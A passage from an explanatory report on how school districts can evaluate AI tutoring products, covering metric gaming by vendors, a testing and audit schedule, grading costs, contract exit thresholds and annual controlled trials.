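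A measure that predicts a good outcome can stop predicting it once a company tries to raise the measure. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds a link between use after 7 days and use after 60, then sends everyone a notification on day 7. Similarly, a vendor judged by whether students solve the next problem could choose an easier one. Someone other than the vendor should therefore write the weekly test and change the questions.

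A predictor that works for one kind of change may fail for another. A weekly test that correctly predicts the effect of better hints might not predict the effect of adding streaks. Companies, including those that make tutors, can find out only by running some long experiments.

### A schedule for schools

A district can't do all this testing for every product. It could use cheap tests often and share the expensive ones with other districts.

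| When | What to test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The paired test, with teachers grading a sample, and a confidential prompt review | A state or group of districts |
| After each major update, and monthly in case of unannounced changes | The same scripts plus some new ones, and a sample of real chats | The vendor, with an auditor the buyers choose |
| Once a year | Learning, using tests without AI in randomly assigned classes across many districts | Public research funds or a foundation, with the vendor providing access |

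The paired test costs little. If a teacher takes three minutes to grade a conversation, 100 conversations take five hours. The four versions in the invented example would take 20 hours, or 40 with two graders for each conversation. An AI grader could do most of the monthly grading once teachers had checked its accuracy. The sample of real chats could show whether students were resisting hints, which Kobler and colleagues measured and a scripted test can't show.

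A shared test makes sense before purchase because many districts buy the same product and most spend little on AI. Districts that change the settings would still need to run some scripts on their own version. Vendors should pay for tests after updates because they decide when to update. But if vendors also chose the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient.

The contract's exit clause needs a specific threshold. For example, the clause could apply if the tutor gave away answers on at least 10 more scripts out of 100 than it did before purchase, a repeat test confirmed the rise, and the vendor didn't fix the problem or restore the old version within two weeks.

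The annual trial should compare the product with the same practice problems without an AI tutor. Where possible, a third group should use the same model with a learning prompt, to show whether students learn less with the vendor's configuration. The product will change during the year, so the trial would measure the combined effect of all the versions students used. That is less useful for judging a particular update, but close to what a district gets when it buys a year's license.
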